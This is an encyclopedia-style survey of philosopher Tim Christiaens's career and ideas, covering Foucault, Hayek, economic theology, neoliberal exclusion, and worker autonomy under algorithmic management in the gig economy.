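# Tim Christiaens: philosopher of work and technology

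## Career and main publications

Tim Christiaens is a philosopher who writes about work, technology and economic power. Since 2021 they have been assistant professor of philosophy and economic ethics at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, after eleven years as a student, researcher and teacher at KU Leuven in Belgium. Much of their research belongs to critical theory, a tradition that began with the Frankfurt School in the 1930s and whose members try to expose a society's power relations and help change them. On PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, Christiaens says they combine the ideas of thinkers such as Michel Foucault, Karl Marx and Giorgio Agamben with debates in political philosophy about domination, autonomy, democracy and technological development.

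Christiaens's earlier writing deals mostly with neoliberalism, the view that market competition should organise most of social life, and the policies that follow from it. People who hold this view want free trade in goods, but they also want schools, hospitals and job-seekers to compete.

Christiaens's later writing deals mostly with the gig economy, in which people do paid work task by task, usually as self-employed workers who find their customers through an app. The company or cooperative behind the app, called a labour platform, connects workers with customers and sets the terms of the work. It does much of this through algorithmic management, which means using software to assign, price, monitor and evaluate work, as human managers once did. A food courier, for example, may never speak to a supervisor. Software offers an order and states the fee, tracks the ride using the phone's location,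 and adds the customer's rating to a score that can affect which orders come next.

Some couriers count that as a benefit. Shaf Hussain, who delivers food in London, told the interviewer for Resilience's *Gigification* (2025) that gig work means "zero rights and zero protection", but also that they doubted they could ever work for someone again, because on the app "I've not got any human boss on me". Hussain knew the companies were in control and still valued the little independence that was left. Any account of freedom at work has to explain both remarks, and Christiaens's book on the gig economy is largely about what autonomy could mean for workers in that position.

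### Leuven, 2010–2021

Christiaens took four degrees at KU Leuven before the doctorate, according to *Curriculum Vitae Tim Christiaens*: a bachelor's in philosophy with a minor in law (2013), a master's in philosophy (2014), an MPhil in philosophy (2015) and a master's in comparative and international politics (2016). The politics thesis was on LGBT rights in Russian foreign policy. The philosophy theses were much more closely related to one another. The first was on Agamben, the Italian philosopher best known for the claim that modern states rest on a power to suspend the law and strip people of its protection. The second compared Agamben with Foucault on that power. The third was on debt, which the Italian theorist Maurizio Lazzarato treats as a way of governing people, and it introduced economics as a lasting subject in Christiaens's work.

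In October 2015, with a year left of the politics degree, Christiaens joined KU Leuven's Institute of Philosophy as a doctoral researcher and teaching assistant. They assisted for five years in the philosophy of science and the philosophy of mind, and later in logic and introductory courses. They also served as ombudsperson and student counsellor. Toon Braeckman supervised the doctorate as well as the earlier master's and MPhil theses in philosophy. According to the profile *Tim Christiaens* at researchportal.be, a Flemish research register, the doctoral project ended on 17 February 2021 and Christiaens's membership of the institute ended on 31 July. Christiaens received the doctorate that year and worked as a postdoctoral researcher between those dates.

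Christiaens's dissertation, *The Economic Theology of Neoliberalism* (2021), begins with Foucault's lectures on neoliberal governmentality, Foucault's word for the ways of thinking and acting through which authorities steer people's conduct. Christiaens accepts much of Foucault's history but finds that it leaves three things unexplained: why ways of governing from different periods resemble one another, why neoliberalism has so much in common with Christian thought, and how neoliberal regimes exclude people who are of no use to their economies.

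Christiaens turns for the answers to Agamben, who traces the history of the Greek word *oikonomia*. It originally meant a father's government of his household. Medieval theologians used it for God's providential government of world history, and on Agamben's account, liberal authors such as Adam Smith carried this theological meaning into modern thinking about markets. Agamben uses the term "signature" for a word that carries an older meaning into a new way of thinking. In *What is economic theology*, Mitchell Dean distinguishes economic theology from the better-known political theology, which connects the sovereignty of the state with a single God who stands above the world. Economic theology concerns order within the world, on the model of a well-run household.

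Christiaens argues that the market inherits from theology a way to justify suffering. Through theodicy, the attempt to reconcile evil with a good God, Christians learned to bear their misery as part of a plan of salvation. Defenders of the free market similarly tell the poor to bear theirs for the sake of future prosperity. Christiaens traces this pattern in the economist Friedrich Hayek's theory of competition, in the Catholic writer Michael Novak's theology of the corporation, and in Gary Becker's version of *homo economicus*, the model of a person as an agent who weighs costs and benefits to get the most utility. The link is easiest to show for Novak, who wrote about business in openly religious terms. It is harder to show for Hayek and Becker, because two ways of excusing hardship can look alike without one descending from the other, so the argument depends heavily on the history of the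 word. Christiaens had already made the case about Hayek in an article, *Hayek's Vicarious Secularization of Providential Theology* (2018).

Christiaens did part of this research in Denmark as a visiting scholar at Copenhagen Business School from September 2018 to January 2019, with grants from KU Leuven's mobility programme and the Academische Stichting Leuven. The school suited research on medieval providence because Dean taught there and it offered a doctoral course on economic theology, which Christiaens took. They later wrote a chapter on Hayek for the *Routledge Handbook of Economic Theology* (2020).

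Christiaens's theological and technological work overlapped. They gave a conference paper on the trader and the computer screen in 2015, and their first peer-reviewed article in English, published in *Big Data & Society* in 2016, was about digital technology on financial markets. They published a book chapter on fatigue in platform capitalism in 2020, before finishing their dissertation.

The pandemic also drew Christiaens into public debate. Agamben had attacked the emergency measures against COVID-19 as a new state of exception, which appalled many admirers of his earlier books. Christiaens responded in March 2020 with a blog essay, "Must Society be Defended from Agamben?" Christiaens and the cultural theorist Stijn De Cauwer interviewed the philosopher Roberto Esposito about the politics of immunity. In 2021 Christiaens helped translate Agamben's pandemic writings into Dutch and added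 an afterword. Christiaens also wrote newspaper pieces during this period. One, with O. Malay, called for a lockdown "without disposable labour", and others, with a larger group of co-signatories, argued for nationalising Brussels Airlines.

### Tilburg since 2021

At Tilburg University, Christiaens belongs to the research group Philosophy of Humanity, Culture, and Ethics (PHC&E), which Martine Prange heads. Its members work mainly on modern and contemporary continental philosophy. Christiaens became the group's secretary in 2022. The Department of Philosophy now presents its research as one programme, Tilburg Research in Philosophy, though PHC&E still has its own entry in the university's research portal.

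Christiaens's teaching closely follows their research, and several of their courses teach philosophy to students who may later become managers. Since 2022 they have taught Digitalization and the Meaning of Work. When the course began, they were working on alienation, Marx's term for what happens when workers lose control over their own activity and come to experience it as foreign. Their other courses at the time included Political Philosophy and Organization Studies, Philosophical Perspectives on Business and Entrepreneurship, and a Dutch-language course on markets, morality and society.

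Christiaens has also led two research projects, both listed on Tilburg University's portal page *Philosophy of Humanity, Culture and Ethics*. The first, with I. Vranjes and F. Ciulli as co-investigators, ran from September 2023 to September 2025 and was about the impersonality of algorithmic management. Because gig workers often have no shared workplace and no manager they know, the researchers studied how to build community among workers on online labour platforms and how this affects their well-being. The second project, *Voorbij de competitieve samenleving* ("Beyond the competitive society"), began in September 2024 with an end date of September 2026. Its title returns to his earlier subject, neoliberalism.

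According to a biography on platform.coop, a website for people who build and study cooperative platforms, Christiaens is associate editor of the *Journal of Ethics* and a member of the advisory board of *Distinktion: Journal of Social Theory*. Christiaens has also written for *Distinktion*. In *Cornelius Castoriadis' agonistic theory of the future of work* (2024), Christiaens discusses Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where companies post small online tasks for a crowd of workers. Christiaens and Guilel Treiber edited a 2021 issue of *Italian Studies* on the idea of potentiality.

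Outside the university, Christiaens writes for SamPol, a Belgian monthly that its editors describe as committed to social democracy but tied to no party (Samenleving & Politiek, 2022). Christiaens became a columnist there in 2022 and wrote that year about do-it-yourself warfare and about online content moderation, the removal of violent or illegal material from social media, described in the headline as hellish. Later contributions include *Op zoek naar verloren tijd* (2023), "In search of lost time", a title borrowed from Proust, and *De toekomst is gehackt* (2026), "The future has been hacked". Over the same years, Christiaens's public lectures have moved from platforms towards AI. Christiaens gave the lecture *Als je baas een algoritme is* (2022), "When your boss is an algorithm", in December 2022, *Karl Marx en AI op het werk* (2025), "Karl Marx and AI at work", for a course in Leusden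 in October 2025, and *Hoe AI alle banen verandert* (2026), "How AI changes all jobs", in Rotterdam in January 2026.

### The books

Christiaens published *Digital Working Lives: Worker Autonomy and the Gig Economy* with Rowman & Littlefield in 2022. He argues that platforms undermine workers' autonomy when they hand surveillance over to digital technology, and that the same technology could support human development if it followed the rhythm of human life.

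*De kluseconomie: Voor uitbuiting, klik 'aanvaard'* ("The gig economy: for exploitation, click 'accept'") is a Dutch-language book for general readers, which the Antwerp publisher EPO released on 17 November 2023. It covers platform work in Belgium and the Netherlands and, according to Tilburg University's notice *Publication* (2023), draws on Marx's philosophy of technology and on *operaismo*, or workerism, the Italian Marxism of the 1960s that put workers' struggles at the centre of economic history. The publisher introduces the book with an Uber driver protesting in Brussels, with Uber's encouragement, against the regional government's plan to rein the company in. The driver had a family to support and had bought a Mercedes on credit the year before. This debt gave the driver a stake in the platform's survival, so the case does not fit a simple story of workers against bosses. Christiaens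 treats technology as neither good nor bad in itself and argues for platform cooperatives, labour platforms that the people who work through them own and govern. After the launch in Brussels with the think tank Minerva, Christiaens presented the book at research seminars in Utrecht and Rotterdam and at the European Trade Union Institute.

Christiaens's third book, *An Introduction to Contemporary Italian Thought*, returns to Italian philosophy and aims to show what has happened in the field since its international vogue in the 2000s. Bloomsbury published it on 22 January 2026. Christiaens wrote it with Joost de Bloois and De Cauwer, the latter of whom had been interviewing Italian thinkers with him since 2018. The book deliberately favours examples from outside the United States. It discusses populism through Silvio Berlusconi and Giorgia Meloni, with little on Donald Trump, and digital work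 through conditions in the European Union and the Global South rather than Silicon Valley.

The book has five chapters. The first is about why biopolitics, the study of how governments manage the life and health of populations, played so small a part in debates about the pandemic. The second extends the idea beyond human beings to the environment and non-living things, drawing on Rosi Braidotti, Emanuele Coccia and Federico Luisetti. The third is about the general intellect, Marx's phrase for the shared knowledge of a society that goes into its machines. Antonio Negri and other post-workerists see workers' cooperation and resistance as driving economic change, and ask whether workers could take back machines now used to control them. The fourth is about "cyberfascism", the authors' term for the entanglement of fascist politics with social media. The last covers identity, migration and the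 legacy of colonialism.

*Karl Baldacchino reviews An Introduction to Contemporary Italian Thought* (2026), a review for the journal *Critical Inquiry*, praises the book both as a guide and as a contribution in its own right. Baldacchino notes that the authors criticize the populism that sometimes appears in Agamben's work and resembles current conservative talk. This is a considerable change for Christiaens, who wrote his bachelor's thesis on Agamben and drew on him to correct Foucault in his dissertation. Baldacchino's one complaint is that the chapter on machines leaves out *Algorithms of Resistance* (2024), Tiziano Bonini and Emiliano Treré's study of how people push back against platforms in everyday life. The complaint is fair, because whether workers can turn a platform's technology to their own ends is partly a question of fact, and the chapter could have tested its theory against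 a study of what they already do with it.

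## Foucault, neoliberalism and homo economicus

Much of Christiaens's early work responds to a single lecture course that Foucault gave in Paris in 1979, published in English as *The Birth of Biopolitics*. Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan had not yet come to power, and neoliberalism was then still mainly the programme of a group of dissident economists. Foucault read their work as a theory of government. A state that followed it would set up competition wherever it could and leave people to respond. In time they would treat their own lives and skills as a business to invest in, and each would become, in Foucault's phrase, an entrepreneur of the self.

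### Becker's calculating agent

Foucault's main source was Gary Becker, the Chicago economist who applied homo economicus, the model of a person who weighs costs and benefits, to crime, education and family life. Becker treated a person's skills as human capital, a stock of abilities that earns a return.

Crime is an example of why this interested Foucault as a theorist of power. Suppose a thief expects to gain €500 from a burglary and has a one in ten chance of being caught and fined €4,000. The average cost is €400, so the burglary pays. If the police double the chance of catching the thief, the average cost rises to €800, and a thief who weighs costs against gains won't commit the burglary. The state has changed the thief's conduct without knowing anything about the thief's character. Lorenzini (2018), in *Governmentality, subjectivity, and the neoliberal form of life*, calls this "environmental"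 action, because the government acts on people's surroundings to affect their behaviour. Foucault called homo economicus "the interface of government and the individual", and Dilts takes this line as a starting point in *From 'Entrepreneur of the Self' to 'Care of the Self'*.

### Entrepreneurs who take a leap

Christiaens (2019), in *The entrepreneur of the self beyond Foucault's neoliberal homo oeconomicus*, objects that this thief is not an entrepreneur. Becker rarely used the word, and other economists reserve it for people who do more than calculate. Christiaens suggests that Foucault was describing a "manager of the self as enterprise". Foucault may have confused the two partly because he had lectured a month earlier on the Ordoliberals, German neoliberals who wanted a society of small businesses, and then interpreted Becker through their ideas.

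Economists need a separate figure to explain profit. In a perfectly competitive market, a baker who charges more than a loaf costs to make will lose customers to a cheaper rival, so prices fall until nobody makes a profit. But real businesses do make profits, and Christiaens takes three explanations for this from twentieth-century economics.

Economists of the Austrian School, including Hayek and Israel Kirzner, start from the fact that nobody knows all the prices. An alert trader can therefore notice that fur coats cost more in Vancouver than in Toronto, buy them in Toronto and sell them in Vancouver. Frank Knight, who taught at Chicago before Becker, distinguished risk from uncertainty about the future. A champagne maker knows from experience roughly how many bottles will burst and can add the loss to the price, which Knight called risk. Nobody can work out in the same way whether champagne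 will be in fashion in five years. Knight called this uncertainty, and thought profit was the reward for bearing it. For Joseph Schumpeter, profit comes from innovation. Whoever builds the first railway ruins the owners of horse-drawn carriages and can charge high fares until rivals catch up.

Christiaens applies these theories to artists. The theories differ over, for example, a painter who waits tables to pay the rent and is offered a steady office job. Becker's agent would take the job, because far more people want to paint for a living than the market can support. An economist could reply that the joy of painting counts as income too. Christiaens answers that many artists stay even when they are miserable, and that insecurity, harassment and depression must be weighed against the joy.

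The painter might turn the job down for other reasons. She may have noticed that the public would gladly buy landscapes that critics despise, which makes her an entrepreneur in the Austrian sense. She may commit to abstract painting without being able to know whether it will sell, as Knight's entrepreneur would. Or she may give up on galleries and invent a new way to reach an audience online, mainly because she wants to win, like Schumpeter's innovator. In all three cases she refuses the sensible salary but still behaves in a way that neoliberal economists admire.

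Instead of citing the joy of painting, Becker's followers would do better to reply that the painter may be calculating but overrating her chances. The phrase Christiaens borrows from the sociologist Angela McRobbie, "the euphoria of imagined success", seems to describe much the same thing. This reply is weakest against Knight's case, because under real uncertainty there is no correct probability to overrate. But Christiaens does not need to prove Becker wrong, because his narrower claim, that Foucault's readers missed a kind of conduct neoliberal economists openly praised, is supported by the economists' own texts. Foucault mentioned Schumpeter on innovation but immediately treated the innovator's profit as one more return on human capital.

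If Christiaens is right, the common complaint that neoliberalism stifles creativity by making people adapt to the market applies only to Becker's agent. In the other three models, people are supposed to remake the market, so creativity is not by itself a form of resistance. Christiaens had raised a similar worry in *Neoliberalism and the Right to be Lazy* (2018). According to its abstract on PhilPeople, Lazzarato's praise of laziness as a way to release abilities that financial capitalism leaves unused comes close to neoliberal theories of innovation.

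### People whom nobody tries to shape

All four models describe people whom neoliberal institutions try to turn into entrepreneurs of some kind. In *Financial Neoliberalism and Exclusion with and beyond Foucault*, Christiaens (2018) argues that these institutions sometimes give up on people altogether.

Foucault dropped the word "exclusion" in 1973. He thought it lumped together very different practices and wrongly suggested that society has an outside. On this view, a psychiatric hospital separates patients from others to retrain them for ordinary life. Lazzarato and others extended the idea to neoliberalism. Lenders leave people with good credit scores free to borrow and invest, and pressure those with bad scores through extra charges and closer control. Both groups remain inside the system and are supposed to become better entrepreneurs.

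Christiaens gives two cases that do not fit. After France Télécom was privatised in 1997, its managers wanted a smaller workforce to satisfy shareholders, but most employees still had civil-service protection against dismissal. Managers tried to make people resign by moving them around the country, giving them jobs they had no training for and putting them under psychological pressure. Between 2008 and 2011, 69 employees killed themselves and 41 more attempted to. The performance reviews continued, but they were no longer meant to make anyone more productive.

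The other case is Haina, a small city in the Dominican Republic where firms recycle batteries and smelt lead, partly for Western "green" industries. Over 90 per cent of the city's children have lead poisoning. The factories add to the country's gross domestic product (GDP), which does not account for the poisoning.

Christiaens describes both cases with "abandonment", Agamben's term for an authority exercising power over people by withdrawing its rules from them. The sociologist Saskia Sassen supplies the economic explanation. Since the 1980s, companies and governments have increasingly depended on investors, who judge them by figures such as quarterly profits and growth. Sassen calls people who lower those figures a surplus population, and removing them from the count can be profitable. She also finds a pattern of extraction followed by expulsion. In the American housing boom, financial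 firms encouraged households to put their savings into mortgaged homes, made money by packaging and selling the loans, and had no further use for the households after the crash.

Christiaens added to this explanation in *Performing agency theory and the neoliberalization of the state* (2020). In 1976 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling described company managers as agents who work on behalf of shareholders. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, Christiaens uses this theory's influence to show how people came to think of the state as an agent of its bondholders.

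Protest also changes when the state abandons people. People the state tries to reform can refuse to cooperate, but people it ignores have to get noticed first. Christiaens interprets some riots as attempts to get noticed, and quotes a participant in the French riots of 2005 who burned cars "to show that we exist".

The France Télécom case is the stronger of the two because the link between shareholder pressure and the treatment of staff is direct. But the managers watched and evaluated these employees closely, so a follower of Foucault could call it discipline with a crueller aim. Christiaens partly accepts this, saying that the line between managing people and abandoning them blurs in individual cases. The Haina case is harder to attribute to neoliberalism. Governments were measuring GDP decades before neoliberals advised them, and rich countries have exported dirty work under many economic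 doctrines. Christiaens rules out such explanations in a few sentences, but he needed to show how the smelters came to Haina.

### Hayek and providence

Defenders of the market need a reason to accept it when some people lose everything through no fault of their own. The reason Hayek offered is the clearest example of what Christiaens means by economic theology.

Hayek used the word "economy", which comes from the Greek for household management, only for an order that someone plans. For the market, which has no planner, he preferred "catallaxy", from a Greek verb that means both to exchange and to turn an enemy into a friend. If frost ruins a coffee harvest, the price rises and people drink less coffee, though nobody has told them to and most have never heard of the frost. Hayek thought that planning a whole society was immoral, because planners would impose their own aims on everyone else,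 and impossible, because no planner could collect knowledge scattered among millions of people. He thought the state should enforce general rules, such as the ban on theft, and leave the rest to the market.

Christiaens replies that Hayek's history leaves out the Middle Ages, when theologians had already combined a plan with spontaneous order. Thomas Aquinas held that God sets the general design of the world and leaves its execution to creatures, who carry it out by following their own natures. Harm comes about as a side effect. A lion aims only to eat, but deer will always be killed in an order that contains lions. In Christiaens's view, Hayek removed God from this account and kept the rest, including the confidence that unplanned actions will work together for the good.

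The Scottish Enlightenment links Hayek to theology historically. He took from Adam Ferguson the idea that institutions can result from human action without human design, but Ferguson believed that God had designed them. Cornelissen's *The Secularization of Providential Order* (2017) had also traced Hayek's spontaneous order to Ferguson's providence. Hayek's thought therefore descends from theology, as well as resembling it in how it excuses hardship. This does not show that Hayek was wrong, since an idea can begin in theology and still work without it. Christiaens concedes in a note that Hayek may sincerely have thought the Scottish account could work without theology.

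Christiaens therefore adds criticisms of the market itself, one of which concerns the people who lose in it. An investor in the ice-cutting trade lost everything when refrigerators arrived in the 1920s, and Hayek admitted that such people do not deserve their ruin. He asked them to humbly accept a process that benefits society as a whole, and allowed them a minimum income. He also expected them to return to the market. Christiaens answers that many never do. Some young workers, for instance, can choose only between an unpaid internship and a dead-end temporary job, and may remain insecure either way.

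Christiaens also says that only faith supports Hayek's belief that markets lead to prosperity. He uses the work of the economist Hyman Minsky to show how markets can destroy themselves. When prices rise, people borrow to buy more, which pushes prices up further until confidence fails and everyone sells at once. The American housing crash followed this course. The criticism is unfair to Hayek in one respect, because his early work was about booms and slumps, which he blamed on excessive credit. He knew that markets could crash, but disagreed with Minsky about the cause.

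The last criticism is that people obey prices, in a sense, and that prices pressure them to treat enterprise as their calling. Christiaens bases this on Agamben's view that human beings have no calling, without defending it, so the criticism will persuade few readers who do not already accept Agamben's view.

### Did Foucault become a neoliberal?

Foucault described Becker's ideas so mildly that some readers, among them the sociologist Daniel Zamora, have accused him of converting to neoliberalism. When Becker eventually responded to the lectures, he was surprised to find no explicit criticism in them. Foucault seemed to welcome a way of fighting crime that left the criminal's inner life alone. In a 1983 interview he complained that social security made people dependent and imposed one way of life on them. He was also interested in Milton Friedman's negative income tax, under which the state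 would pay anyone below a certain income without asking how they lived.

The political theorist Miguel Vatter reads Foucault very differently in *The Republic of the Living*, as a republican critic of neoliberalism who values citizens' power to govern themselves together and objects that neoliberal government represses it. Vatter wants to build on this power an affirmative biopolitics, a politics of life that supports people instead of managing them. Christiaens (2021), in *Against the Republican Foucault*, calls this a creative reworking of Foucault but rejects it. Christiaens instead proposes an affirmative biopolitics of care, and opens with a passage from Judith Butler about people who never chose to live together but still owe one another a commitment to the equal value of their lives.

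Part of the difficulty is that, as van Wijk (2021) points out in *Beyond the Entrepreneur Society*, Foucault's lectures contain neither an explicit judgement of neoliberalism nor an explicit ethical programme.

Christiaens (2023), in *On the Limitations of Michel Foucault's Genealogy of Neoliberalism*, finds the fault in Foucault's method and argues that there is little evidence he converted to neoliberalism. The evidence consists of some political friendships and a few passages that Foucault never meant to publish, out of thousands of pages. Foucault's dislike of the welfare state proves little, because the Marxist philosopher Herbert Marcuse attacked it too.

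On this account, the main problem is that Foucault studied neoliberal ideas but not their effects. In *Discipline and Punish*, his 1975 history of the prison, he had examined both what reformers intended and what happened to prisoners. In 1979 he had only the economists' books, since hardly any government had yet put their ideas into practice. He wanted to show that neoliberalism was an accident of history, so that his listeners would feel free to refuse the identities it gave them and invent new ones. Christiaens thinks this ideal of self-invention fits neoliberalism too well, because employers and markets also favor people who can keep reinventing themselves. Christiaens calls this a weak version of the conversion thesis, in which Foucault did not change sides but his ethics posed little threat to neoliberals.

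Christiaens's remedy is immanent critique, which means judging a system by what its advocates promised. Neoliberals, as Foucault presented them, promised a state that would steer people by incentives and otherwise leave them alone. In practice, governments kept their prisons as strict as before and never fully adopted the negative income tax. Many governments introduced workfare, which makes benefits depend on compulsory training and punishes people who do not comply. Those who seemed too costly to retrain were left to fend for themselves, as in the cases of abandonment.

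The comparison damages politicians who introduced workfare in the name of freedom, but it less clearly damages the theory. A follower of Friedman could say that nobody has tried the proposal, so it has not failed. Christiaens also quotes Hayek, who wrote openly that the discipline of the market forces people to calculate. But if Hayek expected compulsion from the start, he never made the promise that neoliberalism is supposed to have broken.

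### Traders and their screens

Christiaens's earliest article on digital technology, *Digital Subjectivation and Financial Markets* (2016), examines what happens to the calculating agent when computers do much of the calculating. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, financial markets have steadily drawn traders into computerised systems of data since the 1990s. Drawing on Lazzarato, Christiaens argues that these machines help to make traders the kind of subjects they are. He therefore wants to abandon the usual division between a human who decides and a machine that serves as a tool.

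This goes further than Becker's example of crime. A government that raises a fine still leaves the thief to weigh it up. A trading screen that highlights some price movements and hides others affects what the trader notices, and so becomes part of how the trader decides. But if the decision belongs to trader and machine together, it becomes harder to say who should answer for a bad one, though the firm that chose the software is an obvious candidate.

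## Worker autonomy under algorithmic management

The traders in Christiaens's 2016 article were well-paid professionals who used computers to help them make decisions. From 2020, Christiaens increasingly wrote about couriers, drivers and warehouse staff, who have much less say over the software they work with.

Christiaens already knew the Italian workerists well. They had published a Dutch article on the movement's philosophical legacy in 2018 and reviewed Mario Tronti's *Workers and Capital*, one of its founding texts, in 2019. According to Christiaens's CV, the newspaper *De Standaard* ran their piece "De tweede epidemie: Burn-outs?" ("The second epidemic: burnouts?") in April 2020. The chapter *Digital Biopolitics and the Problem of Fatigue in Platform Capitalism* is from the same year. That November, Christiaens and Malay called in Dutch and French for a lockdown "without disposable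 labour".

In a 2021 piece in *De Morgen*, Christiaens and L. Lauwaert urged politicians to regulate the algorithms that monitor people's work. On Belgian radio that year, Christiaens called for better regulation of the algorithms at companies like PostNL. PostNL is a long-established Dutch postal company, so Christiaens was already treating the problem as wider than the gig economy. Christiaens also reviewed a biography of Ivan Illich in 2021. Illich was a social critic whose ideas are central to *Digital Working Lives*. Christiaens used the book's main term in a March 2022 talk at the University of Twente, *Labour Platforms and Convivial Autonomy*, and the book came out that November.

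### Exploitation, alienation and exhaustion

In *Digital Working Lives*, Christiaens argues that software surveillance leaves gig workers exploited, alienated and exhausted. The company uses what its app has recorded about a courier to decide what to offer them next, and the app then records their response.

Christiaens's account of exploitation starts from a disagreement with the media theorist Tiziana Terranova, who holds that platforms exploit their users by selling the data that users produce for free. Zhao (2023) explains in *Book Review* that Christiaens thinks this misdescribes the business and prefers Carlo Vercellone's theory of "the becoming-rent of profit", according to which companies earn less by organising production and more by charging for access, as a landlord does. Zhao compares platforms to shopping malls. Facebook turns people's friendships into data and charges advertisers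 to use that data. A platform can also collect rent once it becomes the only practical way to do something, such as finding a passenger.

The theory fits Facebook better than Deliveroo. A courier does work that a customer pays for, so the company can profit in the traditional way, by paying the courier less for the trip than it charges the customer. The idea of rent helps explain why couriers accept this, since they and their customers cannot easily find each other elsewhere.

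Marx thought that factory workers were alienated from their "species-being", the free creative activity that makes people human. Christiaens claims, more narrowly, that gig workers lose the chance to act autonomously on the basis of their own cooperation with others. For example, a driver chats with passengers, the passengers leave ratings, and the company turns the ratings into incentives. The driver soon starts being friendly for the sake of the score. Turner, who reviewed the book for *Contemporary Political Theory* in 2023, accepts the reasoning but doubts that it applies equally to Uber drivers and Airbnb hosts, because hosts own property. This doubt seems right, since a host with a ruined score still has a flat to let.

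Workers become exhausted because the software sets a pace that doesn't allow for tired bodies, and if one worker slows down, another is usually waiting for the order. Christiaens also considers the cooking, cleaning and childcare that must be done before anyone can work the next day, which Marxist feminists call social reproduction. Much of it falls to migrant women, the book's "global Cinderellas", who are at a double disadvantage. Single men at the bottom of the labour market have to manage alone and often lack sleep and company. During the pandemic, people who could work from home shopped online, while couriers worked longer hours in more dangerous conditions.

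Antonio Negri and Michael Hardt, the best-known post-workerists, expected digital work to release the knowledge and creativity that workers share. Christiaens answers that "the multitude seems worn out, burnt out and depressed".

### What Negri left out

Christiaens takes much of this diagnosis from the post-workerists but rejects their idea of autonomy. For Negri, workers become autonomous when they take over the machines and decide for themselves what their cooperation is for.

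Christiaens's first objection to Negri is that companies have built their aims into the machines. If a group of couriers took over a delivery app whose software ranks riders by speed, they would keep racing one another even without a boss, unless they rewrote the software. Second, Negri says much more about what autonomy is free from than about what it is for, and he neglects the care that people need from one another before they can act autonomously. In the chapter *Convivial Autonomy in Platform Capitalism* (2022), Christiaens adds that Tronti and Negri drew their conclusions from factory struggles in the 1960s, where conditions were very different from those of app work.

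The objection about machines needs qualifying, because couriers can change a ranking rule much more easily than factory workers could rebuild an assembly line. Christiaens later wrote that workers can recode platform technology for their own purposes, so the difference from Negri is mostly about how much redesign a takeover would require.

### Convivial autonomy

Christiaens's alternative comes from Illich, an Austrian-born priest and critic of modern institutions. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), Illich asked which tools leave people free to pursue their own purposes and which make people serve the tools. He warned especially of "radical monopolies", which arise when a product crowds out every other way of meeting a need. Cars do this when they reshape a city until nobody can get around on foot. Christiaens thinks privately owned labour platforms also tend toward radical monopoly.

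Illich wanted to protect what he called vernacular culture, the things people do for and with one another outside markets and institutions. Cooking for friends is an example. From this Christiaens develops convivial autonomy, the freedom of workers whose tools serve their own development and collective decisions. It has three conditions:

- **Independence:** workers can use their own reason with their tools, and no radical monopoly forces the tools on them.
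- **Self-determination:** the tools allow a community to make decisions together.
- **Resonance:** the tools support the close relationships on which life outside work depends.

For a courier, independence might mean being able to see how the app calculates a fee. Self-determination would mean a vote on the formula, and resonance could simply mean a shift that reliably ends before the children go to bed. Shaf Hussain, the London courier who was glad to have no human boss, had gained something real by these standards, since no person supervised them. But Hussain had no say in the rules, so the same job could give them a feeling of independence and "zero rights".

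Christiaens reads Illich as a thinker of degrowth, the view that societies should stop organising their economies around growth. Beinsteiner (2020), in *Conviviality, the Internet, and AI*, instead reads him as mainly wanting people to understand how their tools work, because a tool that only experts can build or repair gives those experts power over everyone else. This reading may suit the courier's problem even better, since a courier who objects to a pay formula needs to know what the formula is but doesn't need a view on economic growth.

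Christiaens also returned to the subject of their dissertation by writing about Illich. A 2023 article in *Foucault Studies*, *Ungovernable Counter-Conducts*, is about Illich's critique of governmentality. "Counter-conduct" is Foucault's term for the ways people refuse to be led.

### What the reviewers dispute

Turner considers the book's diagnosis successful and its criticism of post-workerism fair, but objects that convivial autonomy may be as empty as the idea it replaces. Christiaens admits that Illich never clearly defined the values that make up convivial autonomy. If workers may choose any values, a guild could choose to pursue profit, and it is unclear whether Christiaens would still call its members autonomous. Degrowth thinkers have definite ideas about how people should live, but if Christiaens adopted those ideas, workers would no longer be deciding for themselves. Turner also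 finds it hard to see how food-delivery platforms fit into a philosophy that favours small, local production.

Christiaens could partly answer this with the three conditions. A guild could pursue profit and still be autonomous if its members understood their tools, could change course together and had time for the people close to them. This works well for independence and self-determination, which are about how people decide. Resonance is harder to defend, because some people would gladly work eighty hours a week for a few years and see little of their families. As for localism, Illich counted the telephone network as a convivial tool, so he cannot have opposed all large systems.

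Zhao is more easily persuaded, and praises both the theory of rent and the unusual attention to gender, but finds the hopes for vernacular culture somewhat optimistic. Zhao's objections concern the guilds that Christiaens recommends, where skill, seniority and craftsmanship may justify unequal standing. Senior members could favour their friends, and a courier who loses out this way is no freer than one who loses out because of an algorithm. Members who disagree about what counts as good work could also bring a guild to a standstill. Both dangers exist in other organisations too.

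Customs that grow up outside the market can also be unfair, a problem with vernacular culture that neither reviewer presses. One example is the custom of leaving housework to women, which Christiaens criticises elsewhere in the book. Resonance would need some test for telling good customs from bad ones.

### Two kinds of domination

Christiaens (2024), in *Platform cooperativism and freedom as non-domination in the gig economy*, uses a concept of freedom that avoids some of these difficulties. It comes from republican political theory, especially the work of the philosopher Philip Pettit. On this view, people are unfree when they are dominated, meaning that they are subject to another's power and cannot control it. A servant with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could do so at any time and the servant could not prevent it. This allows us to say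 that a courier is dominated without knowing what a good life for a courier would be.

In *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* (2022), Muldoon and Raekstad had already applied this idea to ride-hailing and food delivery, arguing that algorithms help a company's owners and managers dominate its workers. Christiaens also treats the technology as a means for the company to exercise power, so the "master" is still a group of people whom workers or courts could hold responsible.

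The company's power over workers begins with knowing more than they do. A century ago the American engineer Frederick Taylor advised managers to do all the planning and leave workers only to carry out instructions. Christiaens finds the same separation in platform work, which some writers therefore call digital Taylorism. Deliveroo's couriers must accept the company's terms before they can find out which orders are available and how much they pay, and after that they know only what the app shows them. Christiaens also cites a study of Amazon warehouses, where only the software keeps track of where the packages are and workers follow instructions on hand-held scanners. If they lose their jobs because the system rates them as too slow, they know too little about how it works to contest the decision.

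Companies can use this advantage to set each worker's pay individually. According to Christiaens, platforms record which offers each worker accepts and declines, predict the lowest fee the worker will take, and offer it.

In an invented example, Ana and Ben are both waiting 200 metres from a restaurant, and a customer has paid €7 for a delivery. Ana has a part-time job and usually declines anything below €5. Ben is behind on his rent and has accepted every offer for a month, some as low as €3.40. The app offers the trip to Ana for €5 and to Ben for €3.40, and Ben accepts first. The company keeps €3.60 instead of the €2 it would have kept if Ana had taken the job. Over 60 such trips, Ben earns €96 less than Ana would have. The next week the app might try €3.20, and if Ben accepts that too, the price it predicts he will accept falls again. He could push that price back up by declining offers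 for a while, but he can't afford to lose the income.

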